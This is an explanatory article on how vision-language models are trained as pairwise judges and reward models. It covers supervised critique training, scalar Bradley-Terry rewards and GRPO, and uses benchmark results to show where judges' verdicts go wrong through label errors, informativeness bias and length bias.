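# How vision-language models are trained to judge pairs of answers, and why their judgments can be unreliable

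## What a pairwise vision-language judge does

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. Developers build these models to answer questions about photographs, read charts and describe scenes, and also use them to grade other models' answers. Typically the grading model receives an image, a question about it and two candidate answers, writes a short assessment, and names the better answer. A model in this role is called a judge, though papers also call it a critic or a generative reward model.

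Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, describe a case in which a judge chose the wrong answer. The image shows a park with a bench, and the question asks for the park's name. Answer A states that the image does not show the name. Answer B gives a name and falsely claims that it is inscribed on the bench. Human annotators, given the same material and grading criteria as the judge, chose Answer A. Their choice is the preference label, which is recorded as the correct choice for the pair. The image, question, two answers and label together form a preference pair. The judge's own choice, called its verdict, was Answer B. Yet when the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it correctly replied that the image gives no indication of the name. They attribute the error to informativeness bias, a tendency to favor the more detailed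 answer even when the image contradicts it.

The judge's input also contains instructions, which vary a good deal. Under one prompt in the same study, for a version of the task that adds a reference answer, the model must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and disregard the order and length of the answers. Of these criteria, only accuracy requires the image, and a grader could assess depth or level of detail from the text alone. The model must write an analysis of one or two sentences and then the letter A or B in a fixed format, so that a program can extract the letter.

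In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) use a much shorter prompt with no criteria. The model must pick the better response or call the two equally good. It writes its reasoning between two markers, then gives its final answer. The text a judge writes before its verdict is called its rationale. Other prompts require a score for each answer. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 read several candidate answers together and grade each from 0 to 10 on six criteria. In each pair, the answer with the higher weighted total ranked higher.

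A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers called a vector. In the basic design that *MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes, a vision encoder converts an image into vectors, and a small projection network translates these into the kind the language model uses for text. The encoder typically works on a grid of small patches, so one image becomes a series of image tokens. The language model then processes the image tokens, instructions, question and both answers as a single sequence. It computes a probability for every possible next token and writes its output, including the verdict, one token at a time. This design does not guarantee that the image tokens have much effect on the verdict. A fluent and specific Answer B can raise the probability of the letter B through the text alone.

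The standard measure of a judge is accuracy against preference labels. Zou and colleagues write each pair as (Q, I, yᶜ, yʳ), where Q is the question, I is the image, yᶜ is the preferred answer and yʳ is the rejected one. The judge is a function f that returns one of the two answers, and its accuracy is the share of pairs for which f(Q, I, yᶜ, yʳ) = yᶜ. Random guessing scores 50 percent, and so does always picking the first answer if the preferred answer comes first half the time. If the prompt allows a tie, random guessing among the three verdicts is right a third of the time, so accuracies with and without ties are not comparable. Zou and colleagues also found many mistakes in the labels of the two benchmarks they used, and corrected them before testing any judge.

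### Pairwise, pointwise and scalar designs

A pairwise judge compares two answers, while a pointwise judge scores each answer alone. In *LLaVA-Critic*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one model to do both, and their example uses a photograph of a small train. One response describes four red cars, a park and some potted plants, and says that the train is traveling. Judged alone, it scores 85, with comments that the train is stationary and that the response omits a building and a wooden fence. Judged beside a response that counts six cars, it wins because its car count is right. The other response also says that the train is traveling, but the comparison leaves that error out. A pairwise verdict identifies only the better of two answers, and both may be wrong.

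In the pairwise half of this example, the model names the winner before it writes its reasons, so those reasons cannot have influenced the choice.

Judging every pair takes many more model calls as the number of answers grows. Ten answers form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, while a pointwise judge needs one call per answer. But Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, warn that pointwise scores may miss subtle differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than relative verdicts when the judge model changes. Pointwise scores can also cluster. In tests by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, Google's Gemini gave most answers about 4 points out of 5 and seldom gave 1 or 2, which makes it hard to tell good answers from poor ones by their scores.

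A scalar reward model writes no text. Its builders take a pretrained model, remove the final layer that predicts tokens, and put in its place a "reward head" that outputs a single number r(x, y) for an answer y to an input x, where x is the image and question. The usual training objective is the Bradley-Terry loss, after a statistical model of paired comparisons:

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer) )

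Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Applied to the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, it gives the probability that the preferred answer wins, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half and the loss is about 0.69. The loss is about 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2 points and about 2.13 if it trails by 2. Training adjusts the model to raise the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected answer's.

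The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a reward of 3.2 means nothing by itself. Some developers add a penalty that keeps the scores near zero.

A scalar model is trained on pairs but scores each answer separately when in use. This makes it fast and means it cannot favor an answer for being shown first. Its scores also always give a consistent ranking, whereas a pairwise judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. However, users cannot see why an answer got its score. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) add in *R1-Reward* that a scalar model makes no use of the written explanations that careful annotators supply with their choices.

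A generative pairwise judge makes the same decision by predicting text. In its simplest form, training minimizes −log π(w = l | s), where s is the whole input including both answers, w is the letter the model writes, l is the label "A" or "B", and π is the probability the model assigns to writing that label. The model can also write a rationale before the letter. This gives the user an argument to inspect and lets the judge use what the underlying model has already learned, but generating the text takes much more computation than producing one number.

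The designs overlap. *GenRM*, described in the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), prompts a model to say whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. A hybrid design, which *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) classes as a generative model with scalar output, writes a critique and then produces a number.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, compared these designs using the same set of about 200,000 preference pairs. On Multimodal RewardBench, a generative judge that reasons at length before giving its verdict scored 76.8 percent and the scalar model 70.0, but on VL-RewardBench the scalar model did better, with 75.6 against 71.4. The judge's biggest leads were in coding (79.6 against 49.3) and in safety and bias (99.6 against 42.9, where the scalar model did worse than guessing). The hybrid trailed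 both on each benchmark. Its score depends on its critique, so a poor critique makes the score worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the judge's advantage in coding and safety comes from knowledge already in the underlying model, and that a scalar model with suitable training data would not necessarily be worse. They chose the scalar design for their own system, partly because it takes less compute to run during reinforcement learning.

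Recent scores on VL-RewardBench include 83.5 percent for the scalar model in *DT2IT-MRM* and 75.9 percent for the generative judge in *MSRL*. The two models differ in training data as well as design, so design alone may not explain the gap.

### What training means here

Training starts from an existing vision-language model and changes its parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, in small steps.

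Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) requires a target text for each input. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token at each position in the target. For a judge, the target is a verdict, often with written reasons. Xiong and colleagues took pairs with recorded preferences and had GPT-4o write the reasons. A model trained this way learns to reproduce another author's assessments, including any mistakes in them.

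Reinforcement learning trains the model without target text. The model samples complete outputs, called rollouts, and a rule gives each one a number called the reward. Training then makes high-reward outputs more likely. For a judge, the reward can be 1 if the verdict matches the preference label and 0 if it does not, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

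Under such a rule, the content of the rationale does not affect the reward. In the park example, a rollout that picks Answer A gets a reward of 1 whether the model examined the bench and found no inscription or chose Answer A because it is shorter.

### Where the verdicts go

One use of judges is to evaluate models by comparing their answers to open-ended questions, which no program can check against a key. Without a judge, a developer would have to pay people to read the answers.

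Another use is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers to one question and the judge picks the one to keep. Wang and colleagues used the same model to write up to 128 answers per question and to judge them. The third use is as a source of reward when a developer trains another model by reinforcement learning. The judge compares that model's outputs, and its verdicts determine which ones the training reinforces.

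In evaluation, an error like the one about the park gives the wrong model a win. In best-of-N selection, the user gets an invented name even though an honest answer was available. The error is probably worst when the judgment is used as a reward, because training would then make the model being trained more likely to invent names.

### Origins

The practice began with text. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether strong language models could replace human graders of chatbots. They described pairwise comparison, single-answer grading, and a variant that supplies a reference solution. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. But it also misjudged answers to an elementary math question that it could solve when asked separately, a failure much like the one in the park example.

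Chen and colleagues extended the question to images in 2024. They collected 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 datasets, had six models write about 17,000 responses, and tested eleven models as judges on three tasks. In scoring, the judges rated single responses from 1 to 5, and the measure was the correlation with human ratings. In pair comparison, they chose the better of two responses. In batch ranking, they ranked several responses, and the measure was the distance from the human ranking, so a lower number is better. Average results for five of the judges were as follows.

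| Judge | Scoring (correlation) | Pairs, ties included (accuracy) | Pairs, ties excluded (accuracy) | Ranking (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.490 | 0.636 | 0.773 | 0.361 |
| Gemini | 0.304 | 0.509 | 0.615 | 0.432 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34b | 0.184 | 0.460 | 0.648 | 0.501 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 0.170 | 0.438 | 0.644 | 0.486 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13b | 0.225 | 0.384 | 0.504 | 0.597 |

OpenAI's GPT-4V came first in every column. LLaVA-1.5-13b, a small open model, did no better than chance on pairs without ties. Chen and colleagues concluded that models judge pairs well and do much worse at scoring and ranking, but the table measures scoring by correlation, pair judgments by accuracy and rankings by distance, so the results can't be compared directly. A separate check gives stronger evidence. Human reviewers marked each judgment yes or no, and agreed with 79.3 percent of GPT-4V's pair verdicts, 69.9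 percent of its scores and 62.1 percent of its rankings. Six of the paper's own authors provided the human labels behind the table, which is a narrow basis for a standard of human preference.

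## Supervised training on preference pairs and written critiques

GPT-4V, Gemini and the other models in *MLLM-as-a-Judge* were not specifically trained to judge. Supervised fine-tuning provides this training in four steps. First, developers collect questions about images, with answers from several models so that the answers vary in quality and style. Second, they obtain a preference label for each pair of answers. Third, a stronger model writes a rationale that supports the label. Finally, developers train the judge to reproduce the rationale and the label.

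### The training loss

Let t₁, t₂, …, tₙ be the tokens of the target text and, as before, let s be the judge's whole input. The loss, known as next-token cross-entropy, is

loss = −Σₖ log π(tₖ | s, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all n target tokens, and π is again the model's probability for each one, given the input and the earlier part of the target. Every target token counts equally, and very few of them belong to the verdict.

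Xiong and colleagues print one training target in full, the train comparison described earlier. It has 89 words and opens with "Response B is better than response A". A single letter identifies the winner. Suppose that before training the model gives this letter a probability of one half, which adds 0.69 to the loss, and that a hundred other tokens add 0.5 each. The letter then accounts for a little over 1 percent of the total loss, and the rest depends on how well the model imitates the wording of the rationale. A model could therefore reduce its loss substantially by learning GPT-4o's phrasing, without getting any better at choosing the winner.

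Parts of the rationale describe the image, such as the statement that the train has four red cars. But Response B also contains the words "four red cars", so once the model has the letter B, it can copy them from that response.

Putting the rationale first doesn't solve this, because the rationale already argues for one of the answers and the model can predict the letter from it without using the image. During training the rationale always comes from the target text, but in use the model has to write its own.

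### LLaVA-Critic

*Prometheus-Vision* (2024) was an early open model of this kind. Its training data combined about 15,000 narrow scoring criteria with 150,000 pieces of feedback from GPT-4V. It scores a single answer against a criterion the user supplies, and it cannot follow prompts that ask it to compare answers.

LLaVA-Critic, released later in 2024, covers both tasks with about 113,000 training examples. For the pointwise part, Xiong and colleagues took 18,915 image-question pairs from eight public datasets, ranging from everyday conversation to medical images. The answers came from VLFeedback, a collection of outputs from 12 models, and GPT-4o added reference answers. The researchers took evaluation prompts from seven benchmarks that already used GPT models as judges. GPT-4o then scored the answers under these prompts and justified each score, which produced 72,782 examples.

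The 40,100 pairwise examples started from existing preferences:

| Source | Pairs | Origin of the label |
|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 20,000 | GPT-4V's ratings, with an average gap above 0.6 |
| VLFeedback, ties | 5,000 | Identical GPT-4V ratings on all three scales |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 9,400 | Human raters |
| RLHF-V | 5,700 | Human corrections of a model's answer |

GPT-4o then added the reasons, and the researchers randomly assigned each pair one of 30 prompt templates. One template lists five criteria: accuracy about objects, their relationships and their attributes, followed by helpfulness and ethics. The first three require the judge to compare the answers with a "ground truth answer", but the template has no slot for one. Another template has no criteria, just a request for a professional assessment with detailed reasons.

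The starting models were the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-OneVision, and training took one pass through the data. The table shows the main results. The pair columns give how often a model's choice matched the human preference, excluding ties. WildVision is a collection of votes by users who compared models online.

| Judge | Correlation with GPT-4o's scores | WildVision pairs (%) | *MLLM-as-a-Judge* pairs (%) |
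|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.364 | 64.0 | 55.0 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.732 | 72.2 | 68.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 0.634 | 70.8 | 70.1 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.754 | 73.6 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | – | 73.4 | 73.6 |

The small model gained 13.9 points on the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* pairs, and the large one gained only 1.4. The large model's gain is hard to interpret because GPT-4V's score on this benchmark differed by 5.6 points, from 77.3 percent in the original paper to 71.7 when Xiong and colleagues ran it. The correlations look more impressive, but GPT-4o also wrote the scores in the training data, so a judge can raise its correlation by learning how GPT-4o uses the scale.

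Training on ratings also improved comparisons. On the same benchmark, the 7B model reached 66.4 percent on pairs after training on the pointwise data alone, 65.9 percent after training on the pairwise data alone, and 68.9 percent after training on both. A model can therefore learn much of the pairwise task without seeing any pairs in training, although a single rating may be less useful for training than a single pair, since the pointwise set is nearly twice as large.

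Critic training had mixed effects on the model's own answers to visual questions. The 7B model's score rose from 67.8 to 69.4 on a test of visual chat but fell from 61.7 to 58.9 on MMStar, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. The evidence of such losses is stronger for reward models that score generated pictures. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one such model, HPSv3, on composition, position and counting. It got 76.5 percent right, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the vision-language model it started from, got 89.4 percent. In the researchers' own training runs, adjusting the probability of the word "Yes" preserved more visual skill than adding a reward head but fitted human preferences less well. Judges that write text may therefore lose less visual skill than scalar models, but the study did not test judges of text answers.

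### Sources of preference labels

Human raters are the most direct source of preferences, but they are slow and don't always agree. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that checking and classifying a pair took about 65 seconds. On a sample of 100 pairs, the annotators had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. They were graduate students in the field and had detailed guidelines, so ordinary raters would probably agree less.

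A GPT annotator is cheaper than human raters, and it supplied 25,000 of LLaVA-Critic's 40,100 pairwise labels, but its errors are more likely to be systematic. Li and colleagues warn that AI annotators can favor text written by models, or a particular style. Random mistakes by human raters partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a judge will learn a consistent bias as if it were part of the task. Xiong and colleagues kept only pairs with a large gap between ratings, which removes close calls but not cases where the annotator rated the worse answer much higher. GPT-4o then receives the preference and writes reasons for it, which can make these mistakes worse by adding a fluent argument for the wrong answer.

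The human checks in VL-RewardBench give some idea of how many existing labels are unusable. VL-RewardBench started with 3,785 pairs from public preference datasets, all of which several small models had misjudged, and kept only 932 after the checks. Wrong labels explain only some of the removals, because the reviewers also removed pairs whose answers were both wrong or differed only in style, and pairs with poor images or questions that needed expert knowledge. Selecting pairs that models misjudge also raises the share of wrong labels, because a model that judges a mislabeled pair correctly is counted as wrong.

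When a question has a known answer, as multiple-choice and numerical problems do, a program can label a response that reaches it as better than one that doesn't, without a rater. This label is reliable about the final answer but doesn't reflect how the response got there, so a lucky guess beats a careful solution with a slip in the last line. This method also can't label pairs of image descriptions.

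Training on pairs labeled with known correct answers does not necessarily produce the best judge. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared these labels with majority votes. They sampled 16 answers per question from a model and treated the most common answer as correct if at least five samples agreed. Judges trained on the majority-vote pairs did better than judges trained on the known answers, by an average of 8.6 percent on VL-RewardBench's reasoning questions and 9.5 percent on visual questions in Multimodal RewardBench. Part of the reason is that majority voting left more usable training examples. With equal amounts of data, the majority-vote judges still did better, but by a smaller margin.

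Lin and colleagues suggest that a correct verdict can come with bad reasoning, which then enters the training data. They show a rationale that favors the right response for its style and misses a transcription error in the other response. But verdicts chosen by majority vote can also come with bad reasoning, so this does not fully explain the difference. Perhaps majority voting selects questions that the model understands well enough to judge soundly.

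### Critic training on harder pairs

Li and colleagues also tested critic training on VL-RewardBench, which contains many pairs that small models misjudge. Before critic training, the 7B LLaVA-OneVision got about 38 percent right. A pairwise critic, which compares the two answers, reached 47.4 percent, and a pointwise critic, which scores each answer alone, reached 52.9 percent. The pointwise critic led by 9.1 points on hallucination (claims about things that are not in the image), but the pairwise critic did better on reasoning, with 60.0 percent.

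These gains probably overstate the improvement in judgment. One of the small models used to select the hard pairs was closely related to the model under test, which is why the untrained score is so far below 50 percent. Almost any change in the tested model's behavior would move its score toward 50 percent, and the pairwise critic still scored below that. The comparison also excluded every pair on which the pointwise critic failed to give a readable score, which favors that critic.

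The reasoning pairs did not go through the same filter, and the untrained model already scored 57.1 percent on the full set of them. The pairwise critic's advantage on reasoning may not be robust either. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) reports only 53.8 percent for LLaVA-Critic on these questions.

Later judges have far surpassed Li and colleagues' 2024 figures. Wang and colleagues' judge, UnifiedReward, starts from the same 7B model and was trained on both ratings and pairs. Its 236,000 training examples include 25,000 ratings and 25,000 pairs from LLaVA-Critic's data. The rest concern video or the quality of generated images and clips. UnifiedReward scored 66.1 percent on VL-RewardBench, while the 7B model trained on only the 50,000 LLaVA-Critic examples scored 47.4 percent.

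More training steps alone did not produce this gain. When Wang and colleagues repeated the 50,000 examples until the number of steps matched, the score rose only to 49.0. They conclude that learning to judge one kind of material helps with the others. Most of the improvement was on hallucination, where accuracy rose from 38.3 to 78.4 percent, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 54.5 to 60.5 percent.

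General models have also improved. By 2026, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 63.9 percent on VL-RewardBench without being trained as a judge, well above both 2024 critics.

### Injected errors and tree search

Developers can avoid having to label pairs by making one answer worse on purpose. Lin and colleagues did this for descriptions and other open-ended answers. They sampled two answers from a model, then told the model to insert errors into one. In their example, a bustling downtown with skyscrapers of 40 to 50 stories becomes a quiet suburb with colonial buildings of 10 to 15 stories. They treated the unaltered answer as the better one, but it may contain mistakes of its own, so the label is right only if the inserted errors outweigh them.

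The judge in this study, an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, also wrote its own rationales. The researchers kept a pair only if the judge chose the correct answer whichever answer came first. They then trained the judge on its rationales and verdicts for those pairs and repeated the process. The share of data they kept rose from 19 percent at the start to 43 percent by the fourth round. The judge's accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 38.3 to 53.8 percent, about the same as that of a Llama model eight times its size.

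The improvement was largest on errors like the injected ones. Hallucination accuracy rose from 30.4 to 51.4 percent, while accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench's safety questions rose only from 31.7 to 32.9 percent. The training pairs contained no deliberately harmful answers.

In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a different method to address length bias. They had found that Qwen3-VL-8B chose a bare correct answer over a long, wrong solution only 2.7 percent of the time.

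Chen and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which treats a solution as a path through a tree whose branches are possible next steps. A program tries many continuations, estimates how likely each path is to be correct, and uses the estimates to decide where to search next. They kept short and long correct solutions, as well as short and long wrong ones, and paired each kind of correct solution with each kind of wrong one. If the four combinations are about equally common, the judge can't use length to predict which solution is correct.

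The researchers added 13,000 of these pairs to about 142,000 from public datasets. The training target was only "Answer X is better", with no rationale, so nearly all of the loss depended on the choice of answer. M-JudgeBench is the researchers' own benchmark. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B, in percent, were as follows:

| Training data | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | M-JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
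| None | 63.9 | 65.7 | 50.8 |
| Public pairs | 77.2 | 65.4 | 53.5 |
| Public and tree-search pairs | 76.8 | 65.7 | 57.5 |

Training on the public pairs raised the VL-RewardBench score by 13 points but did not improve the Multimodal RewardBench score. Two of the public datasets, RLAIF-V and POVID, are also sources for VL-RewardBench. Chen and colleagues removed the overlapping questions, but the remaining pairs still resemble the test, which may account for some of the gain.

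The tree-search pairs made a clear difference only on M-JudgeBench, which contains the same contrasts of length and correctness as the pairs. Accuracy on its length questions rose from 26.2 to 34.2 percent, still worse than guessing. So the method seems to reduce length bias, but there is little sign that it improves judgment more generally. With supervised training as a first stage before reinforcement learning, the M-JudgeBench score reached 62.4.

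Chen and colleagues also injected errors, but only to write test questions. A model inserted one error into a correct solution and left the final answer unchanged. In one example, the altered solution to a family-tree question calls an affected daughter a son. Training on the public pairs alone gave a score of 92.6 percent on these questions, and adding the tree-search pairs lowered it to 90.8 percent.

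### A scalar model without human preference labels

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses neither human preference labels nor written verdicts. Its scalar model is built on Qwen3-VL, with all of Qwen3-VL's parameters frozen. To score an answer, it averages the vectors that an intermediate layer computes for the answer's tokens, then takes the dot product of that average and a vector of learned weights. The smallest version trains only 2,048 weights.

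The preferred answers are captions from the web, and most of the rejected ones are copies with a small edit. For example, the fence in a caption about two horses changes from red to blue. A simple program makes the edits, producing 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, except that it compares every preferred caption in a batch of eight with every rejected caption in the batch.

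Editing the original keeps the author and style the same, and usually the length. When Li and colleagues instead trained a scorer on human captions paired with captions a model had written for the same images, its accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench was 36 percent, well below chance. The scorer had apparently learned to recognize who wrote the caption. A judge could learn the same shortcut whenever its preferred and rejected training answers come from different writers.

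The largest version scored 72.4 percent on VL-RewardBench, against 65.8 for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. That is below the 77.2 percent that Chen and colleagues got by fine-tuning a smaller Qwen3-VL on public pairs. The lead over GPT-4o comes entirely from hallucination, at 81.0 percent against 67.6. GPT-4o did better on general questions (49.1 against 47.5) and on reasoning (70.5 against 66.3). The method would be expected to do well on hallucination, because hallucinations closely resemble the edits in the training data, and some of the benchmark's rejected answers were made by adding errors to correct descriptions.

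The method still depends on some labels, because the researchers chose which layer to read by its accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench. The chosen layer scored 5.8 points higher than the last layer. Editing also did not remove the influence of length. On the benchmark's safety and bias questions, the 2-billion-parameter version scored 99.8 percent and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 18.7 percent. The researchers attributed this gap to length, which correlated with the scores in opposite directions in the two models.

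The type of edit also changed what the model learned. Li and colleagues trained one scorer on edits that a separate image-text model could easily detect and another on edits it could not. The two had nearly the same accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench's main categories, 59.7 and 60.3 percent, but differed by 6.4 points on hallucination in VL-RewardBench.

The frozen model also judges well when prompted to write a verdict. On the one benchmark where the paper compares the two approaches, it averaged 64.6 percent, while the scalar version, which requires less compute, averaged 59.9 percent.

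## Reinforcement learning from the preference label

In supervised fine-tuning on written critiques, most of the loss comes from the wording of the rationale. Reinforcement learning has no target text, so the reward depends mainly on whether the verdict matches the preference label.

In LLaVA-Critic-R1, Wang and colleagues compute the reward for each rollout as

reward = 0.9 × preference reward + 0.1 × format reward

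The preference reward is 1 if the verdict exactly matches the label and 0 otherwise. A judge that calls two answers equally good earns this reward only if the label is also a tie. The format reward is 1 if the rollout puts its reasoning between the two markers and its final answer in a box, and 0 otherwise. In total, a correctly formatted rollout earns 1.0 with the right verdict and 0.1 with the wrong one.

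Researchers call such rewards verifiable. On a math problem, a program can check the final answer against a known solution. When a model judges a pair of answers, the program can check only whether the model's choice matches the preference label, so if the label is wrong, training rewards the wrong choice.

A guess between two answers is also more likely to be right than a guess at a math problem, where a random number is almost never correct. A high reward is therefore weak evidence that the rationale was sound.

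### GRPO step by step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO to train a language model on math problems. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward, and uses the prediction as a baseline for whether a rollout did better or worse than expected. That network is typically about as large as the language model. GRPO replaces the prediction with the average reward of several rollouts for the same prompt, which saves memory and computation.

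Take the park example, where the label is Answer A. The trainer samples a group of G rollouts from the judge. DeepSeekMath used groups of 64, but eight is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that all eight rollouts are well formed, six choose Answer A and two choose Answer B. Under LLaVA-Critic-R1's rule, six rollouts earn 1.0 and two earn 0.1, so

mean = (6 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.1) / 8 = 0.775

The right rollouts are 0.225 above the mean and the wrong ones 0.675 below it. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are, is

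√((6 × 0.225² + 2 × 0.675²) / 8) ≈ 0.390

GRPO divides each rollout's distance from the mean by this number. The result is called the advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i. The six right rollouts each get an advantage of about +0.58, and the two wrong ones each get about −1.73. Each wrong rollout has three times the weight of a right one because the advantages must sum to zero and there are a third as many wrong rollouts.

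The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 don't affect these advantages, which would be the same with rewards of 1 and 0. Subtracting the mean cancels the 0.1 that every rollout received for its format, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 0.9.

Formatting can also matter much more than its weight of 0.1 suggests. Suppose all eight rollouts choose the wrong answer and one is badly formatted. The seven well-formatted rollouts each get a reward of 0.1, and the badly formatted one gets 0, which gives it an advantage of −2.65. This is more negative than the advantage of either wrong verdict in the first example.

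The last step changes the judge's parameters. Every token in a rollout receives the rollout's advantage, whether it belongs to the rationale or the verdict. Let ρ be the probability that the judge now gives a token, divided by the probability it gave that token when the trainer sampled the rollout. For each token, GRPO computes

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) − βD

It averages this over the tokens in each rollout, then over the rollouts, and adjusts the parameters to increase the average. This makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

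The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.2. With that value, once a token in a right rollout has become 20 percent more likely, making it even more likely does not raise the objective. Likewise, lowering the probability of a token in a wrong rollout below 80 percent of its old value does not raise the objective further. But if a token in a wrong rollout has become much more likely, the minimum is the unclipped term, and nothing limits its size, which matters for R1-Reward.

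All the ratios equal 1 at the first update after sampling, so clipping has an effect only when the trainer makes several updates from the same rollouts. DeepSeekMath made only one update from each set of rollouts, so clipping had no effect in its training.

The term βD is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. It estimates the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If q is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the judge's, then

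D = q − log q − 1

D is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. If the reference model gives a token twice the probability that the judge does, D is about 0.31. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, and DeepSeekMath used 0.04. The penalty is meant to keep the judge from learning to produce outputs that earn a high reward without being good.

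Averaging over the tokens in each rollout means that a wrong rollout of 400 tokens is penalized half as much per token as one of 200. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this as a bias and suggests that it partly explains why responses grow longer during training.

### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The preference label then has no effect on the judge, whether all eight rollouts were right or all were wrong. Only the KL penalty remains, and it pulls the judge back toward the reference model.

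Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out how much a group teaches when rewards are 0 or 1. If k of G rollouts are right, the update (leaving out clipping and the KL penalty) points from the wrong rollouts toward the right ones, and its size is scaled by

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

This is the standard deviation of the rewards. GRPO divides by it, but the size of the update still ends up proportional to it. The values for groups of eight are below.

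| Right rollouts | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |

If a judge is right about a given pair with probability p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. For eight rollouts, this is less than 1 percent at p = 0.5 but 43 percent at p = 0.9. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44 percent of groups of eight would be unanimous on a set of 215,608 math problems with known solve rates.

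Easy pairs waste computation, but pairs that a judge always gets wrong are a more serious problem. Reinforcement learning from the label is least effective at correcting the most consistent biases. If informativeness bias leads the judge to choose the invented park name in all eight rollouts, GRPO provides no signal for correcting this choice. Supervised fine-tuning would still raise the probability of Answer A, because the target contains it.

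Larger groups help because they are more likely to contain a correct rollout. If the judge is right 5 percent of the time, a group of eight contains at least one correct rollout about a third of the time, and a group of 64 does so 96 percent of the time. A variant of GRPO called DAPO discards unanimous groups and samples others to replace them. This makes better use of each batch, but the judge still learns nothing from the pairs it always misjudges.

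PrefMind, the method in *Beyond Reward Scoring* (Zou, Hong and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem by comparing each reward with a running average from earlier batches, so a batch of uniformly wrong verdicts still produces negative advantages. PrefMind can also queue failed pairs and present them again later. A negative advantage makes the sampled text less likely but doesn't provide a better rationale. However, since there are only two possible verdicts, making the wrong one less likely makes the right one more likely.

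Another variant, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* treats this division as a second bias because it changes how much each question counts. The division raises the influence of a group with seven right rollouts from 44 to 66 percent of that of an evenly split group. It is less clear whether the extra weight on lopsided groups does harm. In a simulated training run by Bay and Yearick, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

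### LLaVA-Critic-R1

Wang and colleagues started with the roughly 40,000 pairwise examples in LLaVA-Critic's training data. They kept the image, question, two answers and label, but deleted GPT-4o's rationales and the evaluation criteria so that the judge would develop its own way of comparing answers instead of copying GPT-4o's. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these examples using GRPO, with no SFT stage.

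The table shows percent accuracy on VL-RewardBench and MM-RLHF-RewardBench, another benchmark of preference labels. To make ThinkLite-VL, some of the same researchers had earlier used reinforcement learning to train the same base model to solve problems.

| Model | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, told to reason first | 52.1 | 71.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, format reward only | 55.6 | 69.6 |
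| SFT on the 40,000 pairs with rationales | 51.9 | 72.1 |
| SFT on all 113,000 LLaVA-Critic examples, then GRPO | 57.9 | 77.0 |
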